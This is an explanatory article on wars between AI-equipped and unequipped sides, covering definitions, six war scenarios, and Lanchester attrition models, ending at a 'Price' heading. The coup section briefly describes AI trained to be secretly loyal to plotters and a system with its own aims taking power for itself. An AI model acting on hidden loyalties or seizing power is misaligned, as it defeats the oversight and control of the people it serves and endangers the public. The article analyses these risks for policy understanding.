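# War between sides with AI armies and sides without: scenarios, evidence and the military balance

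## What an AI army is and how military balance is judged

An AI army is a military force in which artificial intelligence systems do most of the sensing, planning or fighting. These systems may be robots and drones, programs that break into enemy computer networks, or software that draws up plans for commanders. No state is known to have had such a force in late 2026. Several had parts of one, and the United States, which has the fullest public record, was trying to buy much more. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that in May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst put the budget request for one Pentagon office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, at $55 billion for fiscal year 2027, compared with $225 million the year before.

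In an unequal war, an *AI-equipped side* would fight an *unequipped side*, which has no comparable military AI but may have other strong weapons, including nuclear ones. How such a war would go depends on exactly what one side has that the other lacks. The term "AI" doesn't make this clear, because people use it for three different things.

### Three things called military AI

A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a human to approve. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades. The US military developed a program for planning transport and supply in the late 1980s, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group. Newer systems sift intelligence. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, recognises and classifies possible targets in surveillance data, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems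 do related work with satellite images, drone footage and intercepted messages. Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied models for US operations in the 2026 war on Iran.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divided targeting into four phases: setting the aims, finding targets and choosing weapons for them, carrying out the attack, and assessing the damage. They judged that AI decision support systems were in use, or close to it, in every phase except setting the aims. For example, a program searching for targets may compare a person's daily movements with those of people already under suspicion and nominate the person if the patterns match. A human then decides, which Wolf, in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, notes is part of the definition of such a system.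 This safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, can reduce the human to a passive approver.

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets after activation without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but this one is close to the wording of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how advanced the machine is. Some old machines therefore qualify. The Phalanx, a gun system that defends warships at close range, has searched for, tracked and engaged targets without operator input since 1980 (Sari, 2026), and some classifications even include landmines.

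The same weapon can also be used with or without an operator deciding each attack. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator orders each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a newer case, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final choice to strike or abort. This makes it harder to compare two armies, because a side with such weapons could move from supervised to unsupervised use by changing a setting and an order, far faster than its enemy could build anything in response.

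Sources disagree on whether anyone has fielded a more flexible autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. Transformer's March 2026 explainer, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, says that humans still play some part in the use of every such weapon. Its example is the Bumblebee, an attack drone in Ukraine that completes the strike by itself after a human picks the target. The claim about the V2U comes from Russia's enemy and is hard for outsiders to check. Even if true, it applies only to a drone that makes a single one-way flight. Transformer also quotes a New York Times finding that no weapon had yet appeared that could operate for long periods and identify, rank and pursue many kinds of target by itself. Autonomous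 weapons with narrow tasks have existed for decades, but the public record shows no machine that could replace an infantry company.

On a natural reading of its rules, the United States does not authorise fully autonomous weapons for attack, and Just Security found no report that it had deployed any. American planners expect this to change. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, includes a passage on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and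 reconnaissance systems to field them by fiscal year 2028.

People also use "military AI" to mean something much larger, *general AI systems* that could run weapons research, production, cyber operations and command. Some of the components exist. The Pentagon is building networks of AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal. US Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are developing one for cyber operations, and the Marine Corps is testing another to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters, according to Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a US audit. These systems assist human staff. No armed force is known to have handed its research, factories or command to AI, so this version of the AI army remains a projection. Despite its name,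 the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office supports the existing Maven software and a data platform, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

Arguments that one state could dominate all the others mostly assume general AI, which is still only projected. Evidence from recent combat comes from decision-support systems and drones with limited autonomy, so it is only indirect evidence for or against those arguments.

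### What a gap between two sides consists of

Whether a side has an AI army is a matter of degree. A small state may be unable to build an advanced model, because that takes skilled people, good data and a great deal of computing power, and because export controls restrict the best chips. It can still license a model from a company, as the Belfer Center's group points out, and a militia can download an open one. The side "without" an AI army in a future war will probably have some AI, but it will lack some or most of the following: models, computing power, sensors, factories, munitions, trained people, and an organisation able to use them.

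The gap in models may be the smallest. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators in May 2026 that the United States was six to twelve months ahead of China, the other leading AI power. He was speaking at a hearing on the defence bill, where a slim lead could help justify more spending. He also complained that Chinese developers were "distilling" American models, or training cheaper models on the outputs of better ones. Distillation is one route of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology and the skill to use it from its first holder to others. Licensing is another, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the seller. Even the Pentagon faced this problem in February 2026, when Anthropic refused it unrestricted use of its models and objected in particular to fully autonomous weapons.

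Computing power matters both in data centres and on board drones. Data centres train the large models and run the ones that serve a headquarters. A drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed must carry its model on board, and only a fairly small model will fit. The side with the biggest data centres may therefore plan much faster than its enemy but have no such advantage in drone combat at the front.

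Software that ranks targets also needs data from satellites, drones and intercepted signals. Ukraine made up for part of what it lacked by combining commercial satellite images with secret intelligence in a program from the American company Palantir, so a poorer side can sometimes rent or borrow surveillance.

An army whose software finds a thousand targets a day but which has munitions for fifty will hit fifty at most, and in a long war that number depends on how many munitions its factories can make. This limit explains the interest in *precise mass*, meaning large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for it when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

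Even the Pentagon, the richest buyer, is short of people for its AI work. The division that teaches its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of ten authorised posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The article also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

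Organisation is the component that outsiders most easily overlook. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues in an undated essay that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers and aircraft for the Second World War, but the Americans gained a decisive advantage by organising and operating them better. This is somewhat oversimplified, since Japan was the first to mass six carriers in one striking force, in 1941, and American shipyards later built far more carriers. But the general point that organisation matters has wide support. Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Pentagon office that compares American forces with those of rivals, wrote that a military revolution happens "only when new concepts of operation develop", often along with new organisations. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*,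 likewise expects AI's effect on the balance of power to depend on culture, doctrine and organisation as well as on the technology.

According to CSET, neither the United States nor China had reorganised its forces around AI. This is now out of date for the United States, but only just. The Army issued orders for a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026. Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command was then a concept with a target date of October 2027, and in December its planners were still setting deadlines to firm it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

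### Three ways to judge the balance

Analysts can mean three things when they ask which of two sides is stronger. The simplest measure is a *count of forces*, meaning soldiers, tanks, aircraft, warheads and money. Governments rely on it because it is available before a war starts, but it suits AI badly because software has no natural unit. The Belfer Center's group cites an estimate that all the world's armed forces would spend $38.8 billion on AI in 2028. One American office then asked for $55 billion for 2027. The two figures must cover different things, since the American office buys the drones as well as the software inside them.

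*Results in battle* show who destroys more, who takes or holds ground, how quickly and with what losses. They are a better guide to fighting power than a count, because they reflect training and organisation, though they also reflect luck. They are not available until the fighting begins, and results against one enemy may not carry over to another.

The last measure is *the ability to obtain a political aim*, which is what governments go to war for. The American war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 shows that a side can lead on the first two measures and still fail on this one. The United States and its allies had aircraft, satellites and armoured vehicles, and the Taliban had almost none. American forces won nearly every engagement of any size, but the Taliban outlasted them and entered Kabul in August 2021 while the last American troops were leaving. In a similar war, an AI army might increase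 the American lead on the first two measures without changing the outcome. It might also change the outcome, if machines made it cheap enough for the United States to stay.

### Words for advantage and for attack

Some writers on advanced AI expect a lead so large that these distinctions stop mattering. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way over all rivals and keep that position. It is far larger than the lead needed to win a war, or a lead of six to twelve months in AI models. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe.

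The *offence-defence balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. One measure is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each dollar spent on defence. The higher the figure, the safer the defender. AI could shift the balance either way. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that one layer of drones for watching and another for bombing would make it "essentially impossible to invade a country by land". That would be a large shift towards defence, but Schmidt has an interest in the claim because companies he leads supply such drones to Ukraine.

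For states with nuclear weapons, the most important measure is *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. It depends on how many warheads would survive the attack and reach their targets. A state with 200 warheads in silos that an enemy can destroy in one strike has less of it than a state with 40 on a submarine that nobody can find.

A *preventive war* is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, when Iraq had no bomb, was a single strike with that purpose. A *pre-emptive attack* is one that a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. Theorists often trace preventive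 war to a *commitment problem*, in which a side cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. A state about to acquire an AI army may sincerely offer to leave its neighbour alone, but the neighbour cannot hold it to that offer ten years later.

No AI army has yet fought a side without one, so every claim about how such a war would begin or end is extrapolated from other sources. These are mathematical models of combat, theories of why wars start, technical studies of nuclear deterrence, the history of unequal wars and of military leads, recent wars in which AI played some part, war games, and surveys.

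## The main scenarios of war between unequal sides

Most published scenarios of war between an AI-equipped side and an unequipped side follow one of six patterns. The AI-equipped side might disarm its enemy in one rapid strike, frighten it into yielding without a battle, or outproduce it in a long war. It might also win quickly and then face an insurgency. The side falling behind might attack first. Or the war might take place within one state, where a ruler no longer needs soldiers or a small group gets cheap autonomous weapons. One pattern can lead to another, as when a disarming strike only half succeeds, which would probably begin a long war.

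Writing out a scenario shows how one event could lead to the next and exposes premises that a bare claim leaves out. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists questions about any supposed route to dominance. Does it use technology that experts already find plausible, such as drones, or does it need a breakthrough such as nanotechnology? Could one person with access to the AI do it, or only a state? What materials does it take, how long must someone control the AI, and what could stop them? The answers differ a lot between routes. For example, a cyber attack needs only computers, while a robot army needs factories, fuel and explosives.

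A scenario can't show how likely a war is. Extra detail tends to make a story more believable, although every added step makes it less probable. If each of six steps in a scenario has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 26% chance of happening. Nobody has reliable figures for the steps in these six patterns, so any view about which step is weakest is based on argument, not data.

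### A rapid disarming strike

In this pattern, one state builds *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and uses it to develop weapons. Within a few years, the state has sensors that can find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, programs that can shut down the rival's command networks, and huge numbers of small drones. It uses them all at once, and its missile defences shoot down anything the rival still launches. The rival then has to accept the first state's terms.

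Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this scenario in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined millions or billions of mouse-sized drones getting behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces, while robot factories built thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He expected the attacker to win without heavy losses.

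The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A state that could destroy every foreign city but would lose its own cities in return doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage.

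Bostrom also considered why a state with such an advantage might not use it. One reason, according to a magazine account in Dialogue Review, is that people are reluctant to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. He thought an AI system acting for itself might lack this caution. In a war between states, though, human leaders would presumably still decide whether to launch the strike, and many would hesitate.

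How effective a strike must be depends on whether the victim can retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its rivals but can't prevent nuclear retaliation. It might have much better drones, or a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's power and water systems. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, perhaps by making the oceans transparent enough to track submarines or by building an effective missile defence.

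Most states have no nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance would be enough to disarm them, even if the strike missed many of its targets. A strike to disarm a nuclear state would have to be almost perfect. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten launchers, independently of the others, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives.

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that any rational government would take this risk. He argues that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and that even one that got through could do intolerable damage. He also doubts that a cyber attack could leave an enemy defenceless, because states keep their most important computers physically disconnected from outside networks. Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons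 against Ukraine but has not disabled Ukrainian society.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is less sure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines, manipulate the people who run nuclear systems, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that.

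The strike is the step most likely to fail, because so many new weapons have to work together on the first try. The attacker can test a drone on a range and a program on a copy of the enemy's software, but it can't rehearse the whole operation on the real enemy, who may have changed codes, moved launchers or cut cables the week before.

### How small a lead could be enough

Aschenbrenner's most disputed claim is that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. He reasons that if AI did a century's worth of military research in less than ten years, each calendar year would bring more than ten years of progress. A lead of two or three years would then equal twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress. He estimates that the American-led coalition was about that far ahead of Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war.

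He also thinks a lead of months could be enough, for a different reason. If AI systems quickly improve their own successors, they might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. The better system might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon. Amodei likewise worries about a "runaway advantage", in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and the leader gets further and further ahead.

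In May 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael claimed a lead of six to twelve months over China. At Aschenbrenner's conversion rate, that lead would equal five to ten years of military technology. This would be true only if AI were already making weapons research ten times faster, and there is no public evidence that it is.

Even a tenfold increase in research speed wouldn't produce weapons ten times faster. Suppose a new missile takes ten years, five for research and design and five for testing and production. If AI cut the research time to nothing, the missile would still take five years, so the process would be only twice as fast. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would speed up the factories as well. This is possible, but the scenario then requires a revolution in manufacturing as well as in research before the rival catches up.

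Weisiger adds that war limits what intelligence can achieve. Enemies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. Had French and British generals realized this sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have surrounded the German army. A brilliant AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail. Weisiger also expects the first military systems with human-level general intelligence to have blind spots that a determined enemy could exploit.

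The leading side could also lose its advantage through theft. Aschenbrenner warned that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the key methods, or even a finished model. His disarming scenario therefore depends on the leading side protecting its secrets better than he believed those companies were.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, found their forecasts with specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This gives some guidance on how far to trust what he says about war, which depends heavily on political decisions.

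### Coercion without battle

An AI-equipped side may not need to fight an enemy that can see it would lose. It could black out a city for an hour, or fly a drone swarm over a naval base without firing, and then make a demand. In this scenario, few people die and the weaker side gives up a province, a trade policy or an alliance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe something like this when they write that subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Amodei suggested a milder version for democracies in an earlier essay, which, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts, combined "robust military superiority" with an offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the democratic coalition. His 2026 essay describes a more sinister version, in which a state takes over others with AI surveillance and propaganda alone,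 and the victim never sees a clear moment to fight back.

Nuclear weapons would not always prevent this. Amodei doubts that a nuclear state would use them against a drone swarm, even one that had a serious chance of conquering it. A swarm attack is worse than an ordinary attack but not as bad as a nuclear one, so an attacker might bet that the defender would not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A side that is weaker overall can still coerce a stronger one. In *The role of AI in future warfare* (2018), Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, describes a scenario set some time before 2040 in which Russian soldiers without insignia seize a small farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia to split NATO. The United States and its allies are far richer than Russia, but they have to move a large army across the sea to retake the village. Russia releases hundreds of small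 robot submarines that act as mines. They can distinguish between types of ship and move to fill gaps in the minefield.

O'Hanlon estimated the cost for the port of Riga, which ships approach through water about 40 miles wide. A modern torpedo can lock on to a ship from 4,000 yards, a little over two miles. If robots were spaced one mile apart, four or five would be within range of any ship crossing the line, and one line would take 40 robots. Several lines, with spares to replace losses, would take 200 to 500. He put the price at no more than several hundred million dollars, which Russia could easily afford. He also described swarms of small quadcopters, each carrying a few kilograms of explosive, that could attack aircraft on NATO's bases.

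NATO could avoid the mines by landing in France, Germany or the Netherlands and going overland, and O'Hanlon still expected it to win a war without nuclear weapons. But Russia might doubt that NATO would do this for the sake of one village, and the robots would then have weakened deterrence without sinking a ship. The scenario is partly dated because Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, giving it more bases around the Baltic. The minefield technology was also far from ready for use. In 2013 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, rated it between 1 and 3 on a nine-point scale of readiness.

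Coercion can work only if the weaker side believes that the threat is real and that yielding will end the matter. A secret weapon can't frighten the weaker side, but demonstrating it can reveal what needs fixing. After a blackout, for example, engineers will look for the fault in the grid. The weaker side also has to trust the stronger side not to come back with a larger demand, which is the commitment problem again. This last condition looks the hardest to meet. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled in conflicts with countries that had no nuclear weapons, even though the imbalance was obvious. He also expects suspicion of AI propaganda to harden nationalist feeling against its sender.

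### A long contest of production

If neither a strike nor a threat settles the conflict, both sides lose equipment and people faster than they planned. The side with an AI army replaces its losses with machines from automated factories. The other side calls up more soldiers, buys arms abroad and builds simpler weapons. The war ends when one side can no longer replace its losses.

Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2018, Allen and Husain expected robotic "dark factories", which need no workers, to produce mechanically simple weapons controlled by very sophisticated software. They thought a country's number of potential soldiers would then matter less, and small rich states would gain most. As an early sign, they cited the United Arab Emirates, which projected power as far as Libya with hired troops and a few advanced weapons. Their forecast deserves some caution because Husain founded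 the AI company SparkCognition and Allen, a retired Marine general, sat on its board.

Aschenbrenner took the idea further. He thought an economy with robots doing the work could grow by tens of percent a year and produce billions of drones. Such growth takes years to create a large advantage. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the faster one is about ten times as large after ten years but only 1.6 times as large after two. An enemy could offset the smaller advantage with good defences or a generous ally. Faster growth therefore favours the AI-equipped side only if its factories have had years to multiply before the war, or if the war lasts for years.

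Even accurate weapons can run out quickly. O'Hanlon cites a 1998 RAND study on stopping an Iraqi tank attack on Saudi Arabia. In the study's model, destroying several thousand armoured vehicles took 10,000 weapons, each carrying 40 small guided charges. That is 400,000 charges, or roughly a hundred per vehicle, at an estimated cost of several billion dollars.

Weisiger expects resupply to limit an AI-equipped army. Anything that works well on the battlefield becomes the enemy's main target, and strong armies fighting each other have so much firepower that no system survives for long. Software can improve overnight, but replacing a destroyed drone takes a new motor, battery and warhead.

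Multiplying factories is the least certain step. An automated plant still depends on electricity, chips, metals and explosives, and the enemy can bomb it or block its supplies. The side without an AI army may also remain competitive for longer than expected by upgrading old equipment. Allen and Husain noted that China had been turning fighter jets designed in the 1950s and 1960s into drones. A state with thousands of obsolete aircraft and licensed software could do something similar.

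Amodei doubts that such measures would help for long. He argues that only a side with comparably powerful AI could match the leading side's drones in quality or number. If he is right, a side without such AI has a strong reason to end the war early, by settlement or by escalation.

### Quick victory, then occupation

The AI-equipped side may also defeat the enemy's army but lose the war to an insurgency. In this scenario, it destroys the enemy's regular forces in days or weeks, occupies the capital and sets up a friendly government that much of the population refuses to accept. Fighters hide among civilians, attack patrols and officials, and wait for the occupier to tire.

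Weisiger argues that a lack of military power did not cause the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that AI could even make an occupation harder. If people believe that every friendly message comes from the occupier's propaganda machine, they may reject the honest ones too.

The insurgents would have some AI of their own. Allen and Husain describe how the Islamic State group in Iraq adapted hobby drones to drop grenades, and how thirteen drones attacked Russia's Hmeymim air base in Syria. Russian forces defeated the attack with anti-aircraft guns and jamming, but Allen and Husain ask what would have happened in a larger attack under better AI control.

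Amodei and Aschenbrenner suggest why the next occupation could go differently. Amodei imagines AI that reads a whole population's communications, lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and sends drones to follow every citizen. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police. Such forces could make an occupation easier to sustain, and a country that expects to lose few soldiers might also be more willing to invade. Allen and Husain warned that it becomes easier to win political support for a war when a country expects to lose mainly machines.

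Physical surveillance on this scale would be expensive with present machines. A small quadcopter flies for about half an hour on one battery, so watching one person around the clock would take 48 flights a day. Tracking phones and using fixed cameras is far cheaper, but insurgents can stop carrying phones and avoid the cameras.

Whether the insurgency succeeds probably depends most on what the occupier wants. A democracy that hopes to leave behind a popular government needs the population's willing cooperation, which machines can't supply. A dictatorship that wants only land or an end to dissent needs much less cooperation, and its machines would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Afghanistan's experience is therefore a reasonable guide to how an insurgency would fare against the democracy, but not against the dictatorship.

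### An attack by the side falling behind

All these patterns give the weaker side a reason to act first. It sees a rival building an AI army, or the superintelligence that could design one, expects to be helpless in a few years, and attacks while it still has a chance. It might sabotage the rival's AI projects through computer networks, bomb the data centres, or seize disputed territory that it expects to lose later.

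Hendrycks and colleagues think that leaders who fear a rival's strategic monopoly may consider a preventive attack. They cite two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that serious people discuss preventive war when a rival is about to gain a powerful new weapon, but that governments have decided against it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will deter states from seeking a monopoly at all.

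A side can also fall behind during a war, and its opponent's success can then lead it to escalate. In one version of O'Hanlon's Baltic scenario, NATO gets its army to the front and starts to win. Russia must then either lose or escalate, and it might use a few nuclear weapons against chosen military targets.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's leaders believed that an American victory would leave them defenceless, they would have a strong reason to prevent it by force.

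A state could start a preventive war because it wrongly believes that AI will give a rival a decisive advantage. Weisiger thinks that the real advantages would be limited, and that preventive war is therefore unlikely unless leaders accept exaggerated claims about AI. But leaders sometimes do accept such claims, and the people who build a weapon have reasons to make them.

An attack by the state falling behind might achieve little. That state would need to know how far along its rival is, which companies and governments try to conceal, and it would need to delay the rival by more than a few months. Bombs can destroy the chips in a data centre, but not copies of a model stored elsewhere or the knowledge of the engineers who trained it. The attack would also give the rival a reason to hit back with whatever it has already built.

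### Conflict inside a state

Rulers have always needed other people to fight for them, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when Communist hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Robots and drones could remove this restraint. In this scenario, a government gradually replaces its soldiers and police with machines, and control passes to a handful of people. One of them orders the machines to arrest the opposition or to ignore an election result. Nobody in the chain of command has to agree, and the opponents have no army.

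In March 2026, Amodei warned that one leader could in theory command ten million drones (Business Today, *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army*, 2026). He calls this the problem of too few "fingers on the button". He thinks democracies are at risk too, because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that normally keep its army out of domestic politics. He still wants democracies to have such weapons, under strict limits, and his company supplies AI to the American military.

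Aschenbrenner is most concerned about dictators. He argues that a perfectly obedient robotic army and police would end the risk of coups and popular revolts, so a dictatorship that had them might last indefinitely.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. Officials could openly build military AI that is loyal to one leader instead of the law. Someone could train a system to be secretly loyal to them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is good at planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it against everyone else. In the last two cases the plotters need not hold high office, and an engineer or a company executive might be better placed than a general.

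The coup fails if the machines don't obey, and the plotters would find it hard to check in advance whether they will. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. A system with its own aims could take power for itself. Plotters would also need technicians to charge, repair and arm the machines, at least until robots could do that work, and technicians can refuse orders just as soldiers can. The machine forces such a coup would need don't exist yet, but development is moving towards fewer operators. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that SpaceX is competing in a secret Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands.

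Cheap autonomous weapons could also help the enemies of a government. A militia or criminal gang could buy commercial drones, add free software for navigation and image recognition, and attack officials, airports or power stations. According to DroneXL, the Mexican cartel CJNG already uses drones and AI tools. Allen and Husain expect such groups to print and assemble more of their own machines as parts become cheaper.

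Such groups could cause destruction much more easily than they could take power. Amodei notes that seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else, while people with little power can do great damage if an attack is hard to defend against. A gang with a thousand autonomous drones might kill a president or close an airport for a month, but it would still need people to collect taxes, guard buildings and keep the water running if it wanted to govern a city.

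## What attrition models say about numbers and quality

AI could strengthen an army by making each weapon so good that a few would be enough, or by making adequate weapons so cheap that the army could buy thousands. Models of attrition, the gradual destruction of forces in combat, give a rough idea of when numbers beat quality.

Burdette et al. (2026) at RAND use the best-known of these models in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The first is the easiest to quantify.

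### The square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the model during the First World War. He assumed that each side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers multiplied by the enemy's effectiveness. Let A and B be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. Then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

where dA/dt is the rate at which A changes. Multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so aA(dA/dt) equals bB(dB/dt). It follows that

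aA² − bB²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, side A still has units left when side B has none. Fighting strength is therefore effectiveness times the square of numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example from the RAND report. One air force has 300 robot fighters with a 9-to-1 edge, and the other has 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left, which is the square root of the difference, 92,500.

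The result holds only if each fighter destroys enemies nine times as fast as a drone does. The 950 drones then lose about 646 aircraft while destroying all 300 fighters, or roughly two drones for each fighter. ScienceBlog describes the edge as killing nine enemy aircraft for each one lost, which can't be right, because at that rate the fighters could destroy 2,700 drones before the last fighter fell.

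ScienceBlog also writes that the cheap swarm wins "every time", which is true only because the equations leave out chance. The drones' margin is small, and 17 more fighters would reverse the result, since 9 × 317² is 904,401.

### When numbers count only once

The square law applies when every unit can find and shoot at an enemy, and can switch to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one. Lanchester's linear law applies if the aircraft instead fight one against one, like soldiers in a narrow pass, while the rest of the larger force waits. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, without the square, which gives the fighters 2,700 and the drones 950. The fighters destroy nine drones for each fighter lost, and win with about 194 left.

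The linear law also describes two forces that fire at an area because they can't see individual targets. A shell fired into a wood is more likely to hit someone if more people are hiding there, so each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing one equation by the other shows that aA − bB stays the same.

Real air combat probably falls between the two laws. Long-range missiles and shared radar pictures let many aircraft fire at once, which brings a battle closer to the square law. If jamming keeps most of the 950 drones from finding a target, the battle is closer to the linear law.

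In 1962, the American analyst Seymour Deitchman modelled guerrillas who aim at soldiers in the open while the soldiers fire blindly into the area where the guerrillas are hiding. In his model, a small guerrilla force can beat a much larger army. Sensors and AI that found the guerrillas would let the soldiers aim too, and the army's numbers would then matter much more. An AI army might therefore gain more from better information about where the enemy is than from better guns.

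### How well the equations fit real battles

In 1954, J. H. Engel applied the square law to Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces captured in early 1945. With one constant for each side, his model closely followed American strength from day to day. This fit is a weaker test of the law than it looks, because Engel had daily losses only for the Americans and had to reconstruct the Japanese losses. By his figures, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American, but the Americans landed 73,000 troops against 21,500. Their advantage in numbers was about 3.4 to 1, well above the 2.2 to 1 needed under the square law to cancel a fivefold edge.

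Researchers have daily figures for both sides in the German offensive in the Ardennes, which began in December 1944, and the tank battle at Kursk in July 1943. Jerome Bracken found in 1995 that a law close to the linear one fitted the Ardennes data best. Ronald Fricker used more of the campaign's data in 1998 and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes studied both battles and found that several versions of Lanchester's equations fitted about equally well, but none fitted very well.

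The equations leave out much of what decides battles, such as terrain, surprise, supply, fear and the option to retreat. A commander who has lost a third of their aircraft will usually stop or change tactics rather than fight until none are left. The models help show how the value of numbers depends on the kind of fighting, but they are poor predictors of who will win a particular battle.

### Price

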